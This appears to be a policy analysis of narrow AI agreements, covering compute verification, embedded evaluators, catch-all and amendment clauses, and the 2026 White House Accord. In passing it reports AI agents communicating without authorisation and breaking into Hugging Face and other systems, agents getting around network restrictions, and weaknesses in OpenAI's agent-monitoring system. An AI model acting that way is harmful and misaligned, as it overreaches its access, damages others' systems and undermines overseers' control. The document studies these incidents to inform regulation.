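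The most precise method would be a tamper-resistant meter on each chip. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, so a treaty could not safely rely on them. The April survey cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms and another four years for them to spread widely. If chipmakers started in 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2035. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about attaching a secure processor to existing chips. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

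Training spread over many small sites would weaken any registration rule. Barnett cites a proposal to counter this by limiting the memory of unregistered clusters.

| Mechanism | What it can reveal | What it misses | Readiness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Where chips are made, sold and installed | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Feasible now for new chips; harder for those already sold | Moderate: chipmakers and buyers open their records |
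| Site inspection | How many chips a declared site has, and whether they stay there | Undeclared sites and the content of the work | Ready, given access | High: foreign inspectors enter the building |
| Workload records | How much compute each declared job used | Other operators' chips, and false entries unless inspectors repeat jobs | Billing records exist; trusted sites for repeating jobs do not | Moderate, but high if inspectors see code |
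| Monitoring on the chip | How many operations a chip performed | Chips without the device, and the purpose of the work | Years away in secure form | Potentially low, because the meter need not reveal code |
| Telling training from inference | Whether known chips appear to be training a model | Harmful use of existing models | Works with cooperative operators; connection limits need little new technology | Low to moderate |
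| Interviews and whistleblowing | Secret projects, false records and dangers nobody thought to list | Anything that staff do not know or will not disclose | Ready, given legal protection | High for the people interviewed |

The April survey found that the mechanisms a treaty most needs, such as secure meters and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. It also argues that inspectors need only devices that show when somebody has tampered with them, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, which is more achievable than making devices that nobody can defeat. A broken seal would justify a closer look, though it would not prove that a forbidden run took place.

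### Checks on how people run models

All this is easier than checking inference. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but anyone with the weights can run it on a few. A dangerous model could therefore run on a cluster too small to appear on the treaty's register. Scher and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by proposing to stop development before such a model exists. An agreement signed after that point, or one that limits only a particular use, cannot avoid it.

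*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rates 20 checks on inference, 15 of which rely on technology already in commercial use, but these may still not satisfy an inspector. For example, a company may have a good filter for customers' requests but no way to prove to a foreign government that the filter is always on.

Ansari therefore also considered who might try to defeat each mechanism, from an ordinary user to a state that runs the model itself. The favourable ratings hold when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate capabilities. None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable state running the model. These checks suit domestic law much better than a treaty, because a national regulator can order a company to watch its customers, while a treaty partner has to worry that the other government is itself misusing the model.

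The count of 15 is somewhat uncertain. Only Ansari rated all 20 mechanisms, using evidence from four commercial providers. A second person independently rated seven chosen at random and agreed with Ansari on five. On the other two, the second rater was more cautious by one step on the four-step scale. Their agreement was 0.74 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect, or 0.53 when small and large disagreements count equally. The second rater checked only readiness, so the finding about states rests on one person's judgment, though it is consistent with what Barnett and Scher and colleagues expect.

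Monitoring inference also intrudes more on ordinary users' privacy than monitoring training does. A training inspector looks at one company's project, while a system that checks every request may read millions of people's medical questions and work documents.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*. Altman also promised "employee-like access".

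The negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees about the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six have company computers and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

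OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, quoting OpenAI's post, that the organisations can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. The terms vary a great deal.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
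| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Narrow access, and Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to freely |
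| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run, a narrower remit than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

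Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's arrangements do not give evaluators employee-like access. None of its four evaluators can read its internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that this work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

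Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for having the final say over much of what the evaluators examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support this criticism. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi makes the more specific objection that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessments may therefore find important technical problems without showing the public whether the company is keeping its promises.

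### What an insider can notice

A compliance test checks for something the drafter thought of beforehand, such as whether a run stayed under 10^24 FLOP. Someone who works in the building can also hear what worries employees. As Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio, employees "help you find your blind spots".

In the Hugging Face case, for example, an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication between agents weeks before the break-in. A limit on compute or release would not have led an inspector to ask about it. An evaluator who read the team's messages might have asked, and could have raised the matter outside the company. But OpenAI's staff had the same information and did not prevent the attack, so an evaluator might not have prevented it either.

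Two earlier exercises provide firmer evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could therefore study agents used inside the companies, which a rule on public release does not cover. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it has fixed these weaknesses.

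The public learned much less from that second exercise than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Regulators who read only the summary would have little basis for deciding whether a rule needed to change.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals,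 evaluators will learn little from employees who think they could be fired for talking to them.

Apollo's terms show how a company can control this information without blocking a report. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that information was missing but not what it was.

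Financial ties to a laboratory can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

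Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and the terms of access, and the use of external auditors under the White House Accord is also voluntary. A law that relied on embedded evaluators should let the regulator appoint them, pay them from a levy on the companies, and guarantee them private interviews with any employee.

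An agreement should also protect people who report dangers that break no rule. Many whistleblower clauses cover only violations, so an employee who reported a lawful but dangerous activity that the agreement does not cover might not be protected. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose also protects reports of other activities that pose "a serious risk of human extinction". That standard is too high for a narrower agreement, because few employees could show that an incident like the Hugging Face break-in met it. A drafter could write: "Any employee or evaluator may report to the regulator a serious danger from the company's AI systems, whether or not this agreement covers it." Some reports would be mistaken or contain trade secrets, which is a reason to send them to a regulator bound by confidentiality before anyone publishes them.

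## Clauses that catch omissions and bring the scope up to date

No drafter can list every danger in advance, and reporting an uncovered danger is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. A drafter can provide that power in two ways. A catch-all clause defines the conduct it covers by purpose or effect, so it applies immediately to activities that no other clause names. A review clause sets out who can change the text, when, and by what vote.

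### Nerve agents that were on no list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a binding treaty with 193 parties, has both kinds of clause. According to the text published by the OPCW, which implements the treaty, chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as medicine and industry, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. The types and quantities must also fit the purpose, so a laboratory could not justify holding a tonne of nerve agent as research. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

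The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-designed nerve agents that were on none of the lists. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that the general-purpose criterion already prohibited the use of Novichoks as weapons. Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s but did not try to list them, fearing that doing so would expose intelligence sources and advertise a new class of weapon.

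The parties added Novichoks to the strictest list in 2019. In August 2020, less than three months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another unlisted agent. Its structure combined features of several of the new entries, according to Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. A catch-all clause can make conduct a breach without making it easier to detect. The general-purpose criterion covered this agent too, but no state had to declare it, because declarations depend on the lists.

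### Catch-all clauses written for AI

The EU's AI Act can also cover models below its compute threshold. *Article 51* lets the European Commission decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The criteria in *Annex 13*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the model's size, training data and compute. The provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

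This clause applies to a model only after the Commission designates it. The provider therefore knows whether the clause covers its model, but has none of the extra duties for that model before the designation.

The dropped draft of California's SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, set its limit by the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, so it needed no such decision. If the compute needed to reach that performance fell threefold each year, a 2028 model could match it with about 1.2 × 10^24 operations and would still be in scope.

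The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, goes further in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which it offers governments as an illustration. The draft sets the same limits as Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, including the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. It also defines artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and forbids anyone to develop it "by any means". If a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the other parties need not prove what the developer was trying to build.

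| Clause | Operative words | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force) | "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" | Any toxic chemical held for use as a weapon, listed or not | Weapons that do not work through toxicity |
| AI Act (in force) | "capabilities or an impact equivalent" | A distilled model far below 10^25 FLOP, once designated | Models that the provider never puts on the market |
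| SB 1047 draft (dropped) | "similar or greater performance" | Models that reach the 2024 standard with less compute | Dangerous abilities that common benchmarks do not measure |
| Draft superintelligence treaty (proposal) | "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" | A 3 × 10^24 FLOP run that its developer describes as medical research | Runs within the limits, unless someone proves their aim |

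The European and Californian clauses bring in more models but don't change which activities are regulated. Neither would have added a duty to contain the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A catch-all for that kind of danger has to refer to conduct: "A developer shall not train, test or run an AI system in a way that it knows, or ought to know, creates a serious risk of unauthorised access to other people's computers." Whether OpenAI had breached this clause would depend largely on what it should have concluded from the agents' unauthorised communication in May.

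The draft treaty also prohibits owners of chip clusters too small to require monitoring from moving them between sites to evade it, and prohibits anyone from splitting a larger cluster for the same purpose. This makes one kind of substitution a breach of the treaty. A similar rule in the 2022 American export controls might have covered Nvidia's A800 immediately instead of a year later, though Nvidia could reasonably have replied that the chip met the limit the government had published.

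### The case against broad wording

People need to know in advance what the law forbids. If a clause is so broad that almost everyone breaks it, officials can choose whom to pursue, and cautious researchers will abandon harmless work.

This happened with the chemical weapons treaty's wording. The United States made the treaty's definition part of its criminal law in 1998. Federal prosecutors later used that law against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread a toxic chemical on the mailbox, car and front door of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor burn that she treated with water, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*.

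In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Bond's conviction, though her lawyers said she had already served her prison sentence. Chief Justice Roberts objected that the government's reading of the law would cover "the detergent under the kitchen sink", The Washington Post reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) explains that the Court read the law narrowly because it concluded that Congress had not meant to cover ordinary assaults. A broad clause may therefore also give less protection than its drafters expect, because judges who dislike the result can narrow it.

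The same problem could be worse in AI, where useful and dangerous research often overlap. A researcher who wants to make models more honest cannot know beforehand whether the method will also make training cheaper, which would bring it under the draft treaty's research restrictions. The consequences could be severe, because the treaty allows its parties, as a last resort, to destroy hardware that others use to pursue superintelligence. Developers should therefore be able to rebut the treaty's presumption about their aim, but the draft does not expressly allow this.

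Drafters can reduce these problems by adding a safe harbour, a category of conduct that the clause definitely does not cover. The draft treaty leaves training below 10^22 FLOP free of oversight, and allows two-thirds of its council to exempt activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology. But a compute limit for a safe harbour becomes outdated like any other threshold. If the compute required for a given result fell by a factor of three each year, a run of 10^22 FLOP could achieve in four years what takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP today.

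Advance rulings help with cases near the boundary. Under the draft treaty, researchers can ask the new agency whether their work is restricted. If a developer reports a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved. The agency can extend that period without limit, subject to appeal. To be useful, a ruling has to bind the agency as long as the applicant described the project truthfully. The agency should also publish rulings without the applicants' names, so that others can rely on their reasoning.

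A list of examples is an even simpler safeguard. The draft treaty illustrates its definition of a large chip cluster with specific equipment, such as three servers of eight H100s each in the same building. The text should make clear that the list is incomplete, or a court may infer that anything not listed is allowed. Some examples would be dangerous to publish, which was one reason for leaving Novichoks off the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists.

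A catch-all is still unsuitable as the main basis for criminal punishment. An agreement could let a regulator use the broad clause to order a developer to stop, and impose fines or prison only if the developer ignores the order or breaks a specific rule. Bond would then have received a warning before any punishment, as would a laboratory with an unusual project.

### How existing agreements change their scope

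The additions to the chemical schedules were the first in the treaty's history. Several governments called for them in April 2018, within weeks of the Salisbury attack. According to Kelle, some asked the OPCW's staff to prepare a change without realising that a member state had to formally propose one. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed one on 16 October, more than seven months after the attack.

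Article XV of the convention sets deadlines from that point. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, governments have another 90 days to object, and an approved change takes effect 180 days after the parties are notified. If nobody objects, this takes about a year. The Council recommended the proposal on time, but Russia objected in April 2019, and the decision passed to the annual conference of all parties.

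Russia had meanwhile made its own proposal, which the Council rejected because one of its five parts did not meet the criteria for the list. Russia dropped that part, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020). Russia's objection had delayed the change by almost eight months, but no single state could block it permanently, because the conference can decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails.

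The delay also let states avoid declaring some facilities. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that states did not have to declare those they had dismantled before the change took effect. In April 2018 Russia had announced the demolition of the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok programme began. The new lists also leave out one known family of Novichoks and cover only one member of another.

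The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a faster procedure for changing limits on chemicals it already controls than for adding new ones. Changes to existing limits, called "adjustments", bind every party without ratification. In 2007 the parties used one to bring forward the end of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, by ten years. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Manufacturers had replaced many ozone-damaging chemicals with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Governments first proposed limits on HFCs in 2009 and agreed on them in Kigali in 2016, and the limits took effect in 2019.

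New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, let either side raise a new kind of weapon in a joint commission, but the commission could act only if both sides agreed. In March 2018 President Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Neither fit the treaty's definitions, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without covering them. The existing definitions did cover the Avangard, a new gliding warhead announced in the same speech, without a new agreement, because Russia mounted it on a type of missile the treaty already limited.

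| Procedure | Who proposes | Who decides, and by what vote | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedules, 2019 | Any party | The Council, if no party objects; otherwise the conference, by consensus or two-thirds | About 20 months from proposal to effect |
| Montreal adjustment, 2007 | Any party | The parties, by consensus or two-thirds, with majorities of both developed and developing countries | At least 14 months, including six months' notice |
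| Kigali Amendment | Any party | Two-thirds of the parties voting, then ratification by 20 | Almost ten years |
| New START, new kinds of arms | Either party | Both parties | No agreement in almost eight years |
| AI Act, compute threshold | The Commission | The Commission, unless a majority of Parliament's members or a qualified majority of EU governments objects | Three to six months for objections, after drafting |
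| California's SB 53 definitions | The state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year; a legislator introduces a bill | A majority of each house, and the governor | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027; a bill passed that year would normally apply from 2028 |
| Draft superintelligence treaty, thresholds | The agency's Director-General | The Director-General for 30 days, then a majority of the council | Immediate in an emergency |

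The faster amendment procedures mostly change numbers or add items to an existing list. A delegated act, which the European Commission uses to amend details of EU law, can lower the AI Act's compute threshold, but adding a duty to contain internal tests takes ordinary legislation. The draft treaty's agency can revise limits by majority vote, but a single vote against a fundamental change to an article's purpose blocks it. Review clauses are therefore better at updating old rules than at filling gaps. An activity that the drafter left out may stay uncovered for years unless a catch-all clause covers it.

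It is unclear whether the Commission has used its powers to designate a model or amend the compute threshold. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. The article mentions no designation or new threshold. It also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, defended the Act's ability to keep up with the technology and said that the Commission was drawing on advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts.

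The panel's alerts could help the Commission find small but dangerous models. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, designation is meant to catch models that were previously unknown or that a provider failed to report. But the Commission "may" designate a model after an alert, so it can also choose to do nothing. A drafter could require it to publish its decision, with reasons, within 30 days.

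### How often to review a compute limit

At the estimated rates of progress in training methods, a compute limit that is right today would be ten times too high in 7 to 25 months. Most of the procedures above would take much of that time or longer. The next table shows how far too high a limit would be when a change took effect, if the limit had been right when the change was proposed.

| Time from proposal to effect | Compute needed falls 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 60-fold |
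|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times too high | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 | 60 |
| 20 months, as for the chemical schedules | 6.2 | 20 | About 900 |

The interval between reviews adds to this delay. If training methods improve just after a review, nobody might propose a lower limit until the next one. With a yearly review and a six-month procedure, the limit could be 18 months out of date, which would make it 5.2 times too high at the slowest rate. If the parties will accept a limit up to three times too high, the interval and the procedure together can last 12 months at that rate, about seven months at the middle rate, and about three at the fastest.

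A limit meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach needs a review at least every six months, and any changes should take effect within weeks. Yearly recommendations to a legislature, as in California, are too slow for that purpose, though they may be adequate for a law that mainly requires reports. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the bill's thresholds from 2027 without a new vote of the legislature.

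A limit can also fall automatically. A treaty might provide: "On 1 January each year the limit falls to one-third of its previous value, unless two-thirds of the council votes to keep it." A government could then no longer block a lower limit by refusing to agree. The parties would still need the power to stop or reverse the fall. Heim and Koessler give several reasons to raise a threshold, such as evidence that models above it pose little risk, or a growing number of small organisations that cannot easily bear the cost. Society may also get better at defending itself against misuse.

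Some changes will not wait for a scheduled date. The Salisbury attack exposed the omission in the chemical schedules immediately, but the formal procedure started only when three governments chose to start it. An AI agreement could instead oblige its secretariat to propose a change within 30 days of either of these events:

- A model below the compute limit matches, in agreed tests, a model above it.
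- An AI system causes serious harm through an activity that the agreement does not cover.

The first is more valuable because it can come before any harm. It would also produce false alarms, since a small model may match a large one on a test but on little else. The secretariat should therefore be free to propose no change if it publishes its reasons.

The draft treaty's emergency power is the fastest of these procedures, and governments may find it the hardest to accept. One official could lower the training limit and stop a training run that was lawful the day before. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, but six votes could be enough for approval, because ten of the council's 15 members make a quorum. The United States and China would have no veto. If they insisted on one, the parties could still let emergency changes take effect at once and expire after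 a fixed period, which would give the two governments a deadline for agreeing on a permanent change.

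## Judging whether a narrow agreement is worth making

Once a draft has an activity, a trigger, a method of checking and a review clause, someone has to decide whether to sign it or hold out for a wider one. Six questions bring out most of what that person needs to know:

1. What harm should the agreement reduce?
2. At which stages of a model's life can that harm arise?
3. Which of those stages, and which developers, does the text cover?
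4. Where else could the parties do the same work, and at what cost?
5. Who would notice if they moved it?
6. Who can amend the text, and how quickly?

The choice of which harm to count affects every other part of judging a narrow agreement. The 1963 test ban, for example, looks like a success if the harm is radioactive fallout, but not if it is new warheads.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a convenient test case for these questions. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. It has four substantive points and fewer than 400 words, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

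### The White House Accord, question by question

The Accord's stated aim is broad. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the preamble's call for controls to ensure that frontier companies' technology "behaves as intended". The first of the four points includes a request that each company ensure its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". It also lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but only as examples, since the list begins with "areas like". A company that ignored nuclear weapons would therefore probably be acting against the Accord's purpose, even though the list doesn't mention them.

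Slowing AI development is not one of the Accord's aims. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, objected to this. His complaint is about what the signatories chose to address, so it does not show a gap in the Accord.

The harms it does address arise at different stages. In 2026, AI agents got into other people's systems mostly during training and testing. For a model to help with a biological weapon, an outsider usually has to get access to it first, by becoming a customer, stealing it or downloading its published weights.

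The Accord covers the stages of training and deployment better than its critics tend to allow. The companies would monitor their models "during training and deployment", so monitoring would start long before release. The promise about hacking mentions no stage, and it applies wherever a company's models run, including in a contractor's test environment. It covers the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, Anthropic's three cases, the GitHub post and OpenAI's September training run. The voluntary commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 were more cautious. Under the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, companies would assess risks before deployment, but would do so before and during training only "as appropriate".

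However, none of the four points mentions theft or publication of a model's weights. A company's internal controls cannot monitor what other people do with a copy.

The text also leaves unclear which models it covers. The preamble refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models" without defining "frontier", and the first point refers only to each company's "models". A signatory could therefore apply the controls to everything it builds or only to the models it considers frontier. A laboratory that kept a frontier model for its own research could also claim that the phrase "training and deploying" did not cover it, because it was training the model but not deploying it.

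The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023 had two definitions of the models they covered. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* quotes the July version, which covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* covered models more powerful than the best one their own developer had produced. Suppose the company with the fifth-best model in the industry builds one that would rank second. Only the September wording would cover it. Neither version would cover a new model that only equals the company's previous best, so a definition can itself create gaps. But outsiders can at least use test results to argue about whether a model meets the definition.

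In a separate executive order issued the same day, Trump asked for a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. That definition would not settle which systems the Accord covers, because the Accord's preamble refers to frontier models.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the agreement. Microsoft, which develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign, although its chief executive attended the White House meeting. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Amazon's founder and the head of the chipmaker AMD. No foreign developer signed. The White House's list of companies at a follow-up meeting in December has SpaceX in place of xAI, which suggests that an agreement that names its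 parties also needs a clause on parent companies and successors.

Work could move to a company that did not sign, or to a model that a signatory does not classify as frontier. At present a signatory has little reason to move work, because the terms let it choose its own controls and auditor. That could change if the terms became stricter without covering more companies or models.

The internal team, outside auditor and board committee described in the other three points would be best placed to notice a move. But the auditor only assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended". If those controls worked on three models and nobody had applied them to a fourth, the auditor could truthfully give a favourable report. The public might not learn what the auditor found, either. The National Law Review points out that the Accord does not require audit reports to be published and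 has no rules on auditors' qualifications or testing methods.

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that, before a frontier training run, a company could tell the public or trusted partners when the run should start and end, how much compute it should use, how capable the model should be and how the company will monitor it. If a company that had reported a large run every six months stopped doing so, outsiders who had seen the earlier notices could ask whether it had cancelled a run, delayed it or moved to a method the agreement doesn't cover.

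The Accord has no amendment procedure. The companies promise to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". So the signatories can add detail whenever they agree, but nobody can require them to.

### The December milestones

On 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing, the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, quotes the White House statement:

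- **By 31 December 2026:** each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027:** the companies will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These are useful additions. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas the September text contained nothing anyone could check. The statement also describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which is wider than checking that existing controls work. A company that took this seriously could ask its auditor to look for dangers that the controls do not cover.

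However, an auditor hired in December could start work a month or more before there were any minimum standards to audit against. The December milestone for controls also requires only an announcement about a process, so a company could meet it without monitoring any more training runs than before.

The wording also changed between the Accord, which is about models that access systems in "unintended" ways, and the December statement, which refers to "unexpected" ways. Suppose a company's staff have seen agents get around network restrictions in several training runs, and another agent does so the next week. That behaviour is unintended, but staff had reason to expect it. A company that followed the December wording could therefore leave out the misbehaviour it knows best, so the standards due in January should go back to "unintended".

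### Gaps in the Accord and weak enforcement

Much of the criticism of the Accord is about enforcement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin argues that the Accord's wording is too weak to slow anyone down. Martin worked on the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In an extract published by Homeland Security News Wire, he notes that the Accord's signatories "believe each company should implement" the controls. He says government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a statement using them is false, and that the Accord uses "will" only to promise meetings.

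Martin is right about the main clause, but the Accord's closing lines are firmer. In those lines, the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, though the wording creates no penalty if they fail to.

Stronger enforcement would not repair the scope, as the table shows.

| Weakness | Kind | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of "frontier" | Gap in scope | A compute or capability trigger |
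| Microsoft, foreign developers and future companies are not parties | Gap in scope | A law that describes the companies it covers; a treaty for foreign ones |
| Nothing on theft or publication of weights | Gap in scope | A duty to secure weights and to test before publishing them |
| "Should" instead of "will" | Enforcement | A binding verb |
| Each company chooses its auditor | Enforcement | Appointment by a regulator |
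| No duty to publish audit results or send them to the government | Enforcement | Full reports to a regulator and a public summary |
| No penalty | Enforcement | Fines, or orders to stop |

If Congress enacted the Accord word for word with heavy fines, that would remove the last weakness but not the first three. Microsoft's signature would narrow one gap, but the Accord would still not bind anyone.

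The market can enforce safety only when people hear about the harm. *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026), a defence of the Accord in the conservative outlet Townhall, argues that companies with unsafe products risk lawsuits, lost customers and angry investors. But Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI told it, and customers can't punish a failure that a company and its auditor keep to themselves.

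Existing law also puts pressure on companies. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. If a company claimed to have hired an auditor by 31 December but had not, it would be making a false statement of fact, which is much easier to act on than an insincere statement of belief. The milestones may therefore make the Accord slightly more enforceable than intended.

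Two sentences would do a good deal for the scope:

- "Each signatory will apply these controls to every model that it trains with more than 10^25 operations, and to any model distilled from one, from the start of training until it retires the model."
- "The external evaluator will also report serious risks from the company's AI work that these controls do not cover."

The companies might well refuse the second sentence, since it would invite criticism of work that complies with the Accord.

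### A rough calculation of the net benefit

A simple formula shows how a gap can cancel an agreement's benefits. Let R be the risk from the activity that the agreement covers, and a the fraction of that risk that the agreement removes. Some of the removed risk reappears because people move the work elsewhere. Call that share λ (lambda). Then:

net reduction = aR(1 − λ)

Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk from AI is 100 units and the covered activity accounts for 60 of them (R = 60). The agreement halves the risk from that activity (a = 0.5), removing 30 units. If λ = 0.4, 12 of those units reappear elsewhere, so the net reduction is 18. An inspector who looked only at the covered activity would report that its risk had fallen by 50%, though total risk had fallen by only 18%.

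| λ | Risk removed | Risk that reappears | Total risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 12 | 82 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 24 | 94 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| 1.3 | 30 | 39 | 109 |

If λ is greater than 1, the agreement does harm. This can happen if the work moves somewhere more dangerous, for example from a laboratory that monitors its agents closely to one that barely monitors them.

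A stricter limit can make the net reduction smaller. If a drafter raised a from 0.5 to 0.8 and the extra pressure raised λ from 0.4 to 0.7, the net reduction would fall from 18 to 14.4. A wider limit increases R and leaves fewer places for the work to go. If the agreement covered activities worth 85 of the 100 units, with a still at 0.5 and λ down to 0.2, the net reduction would be 34.

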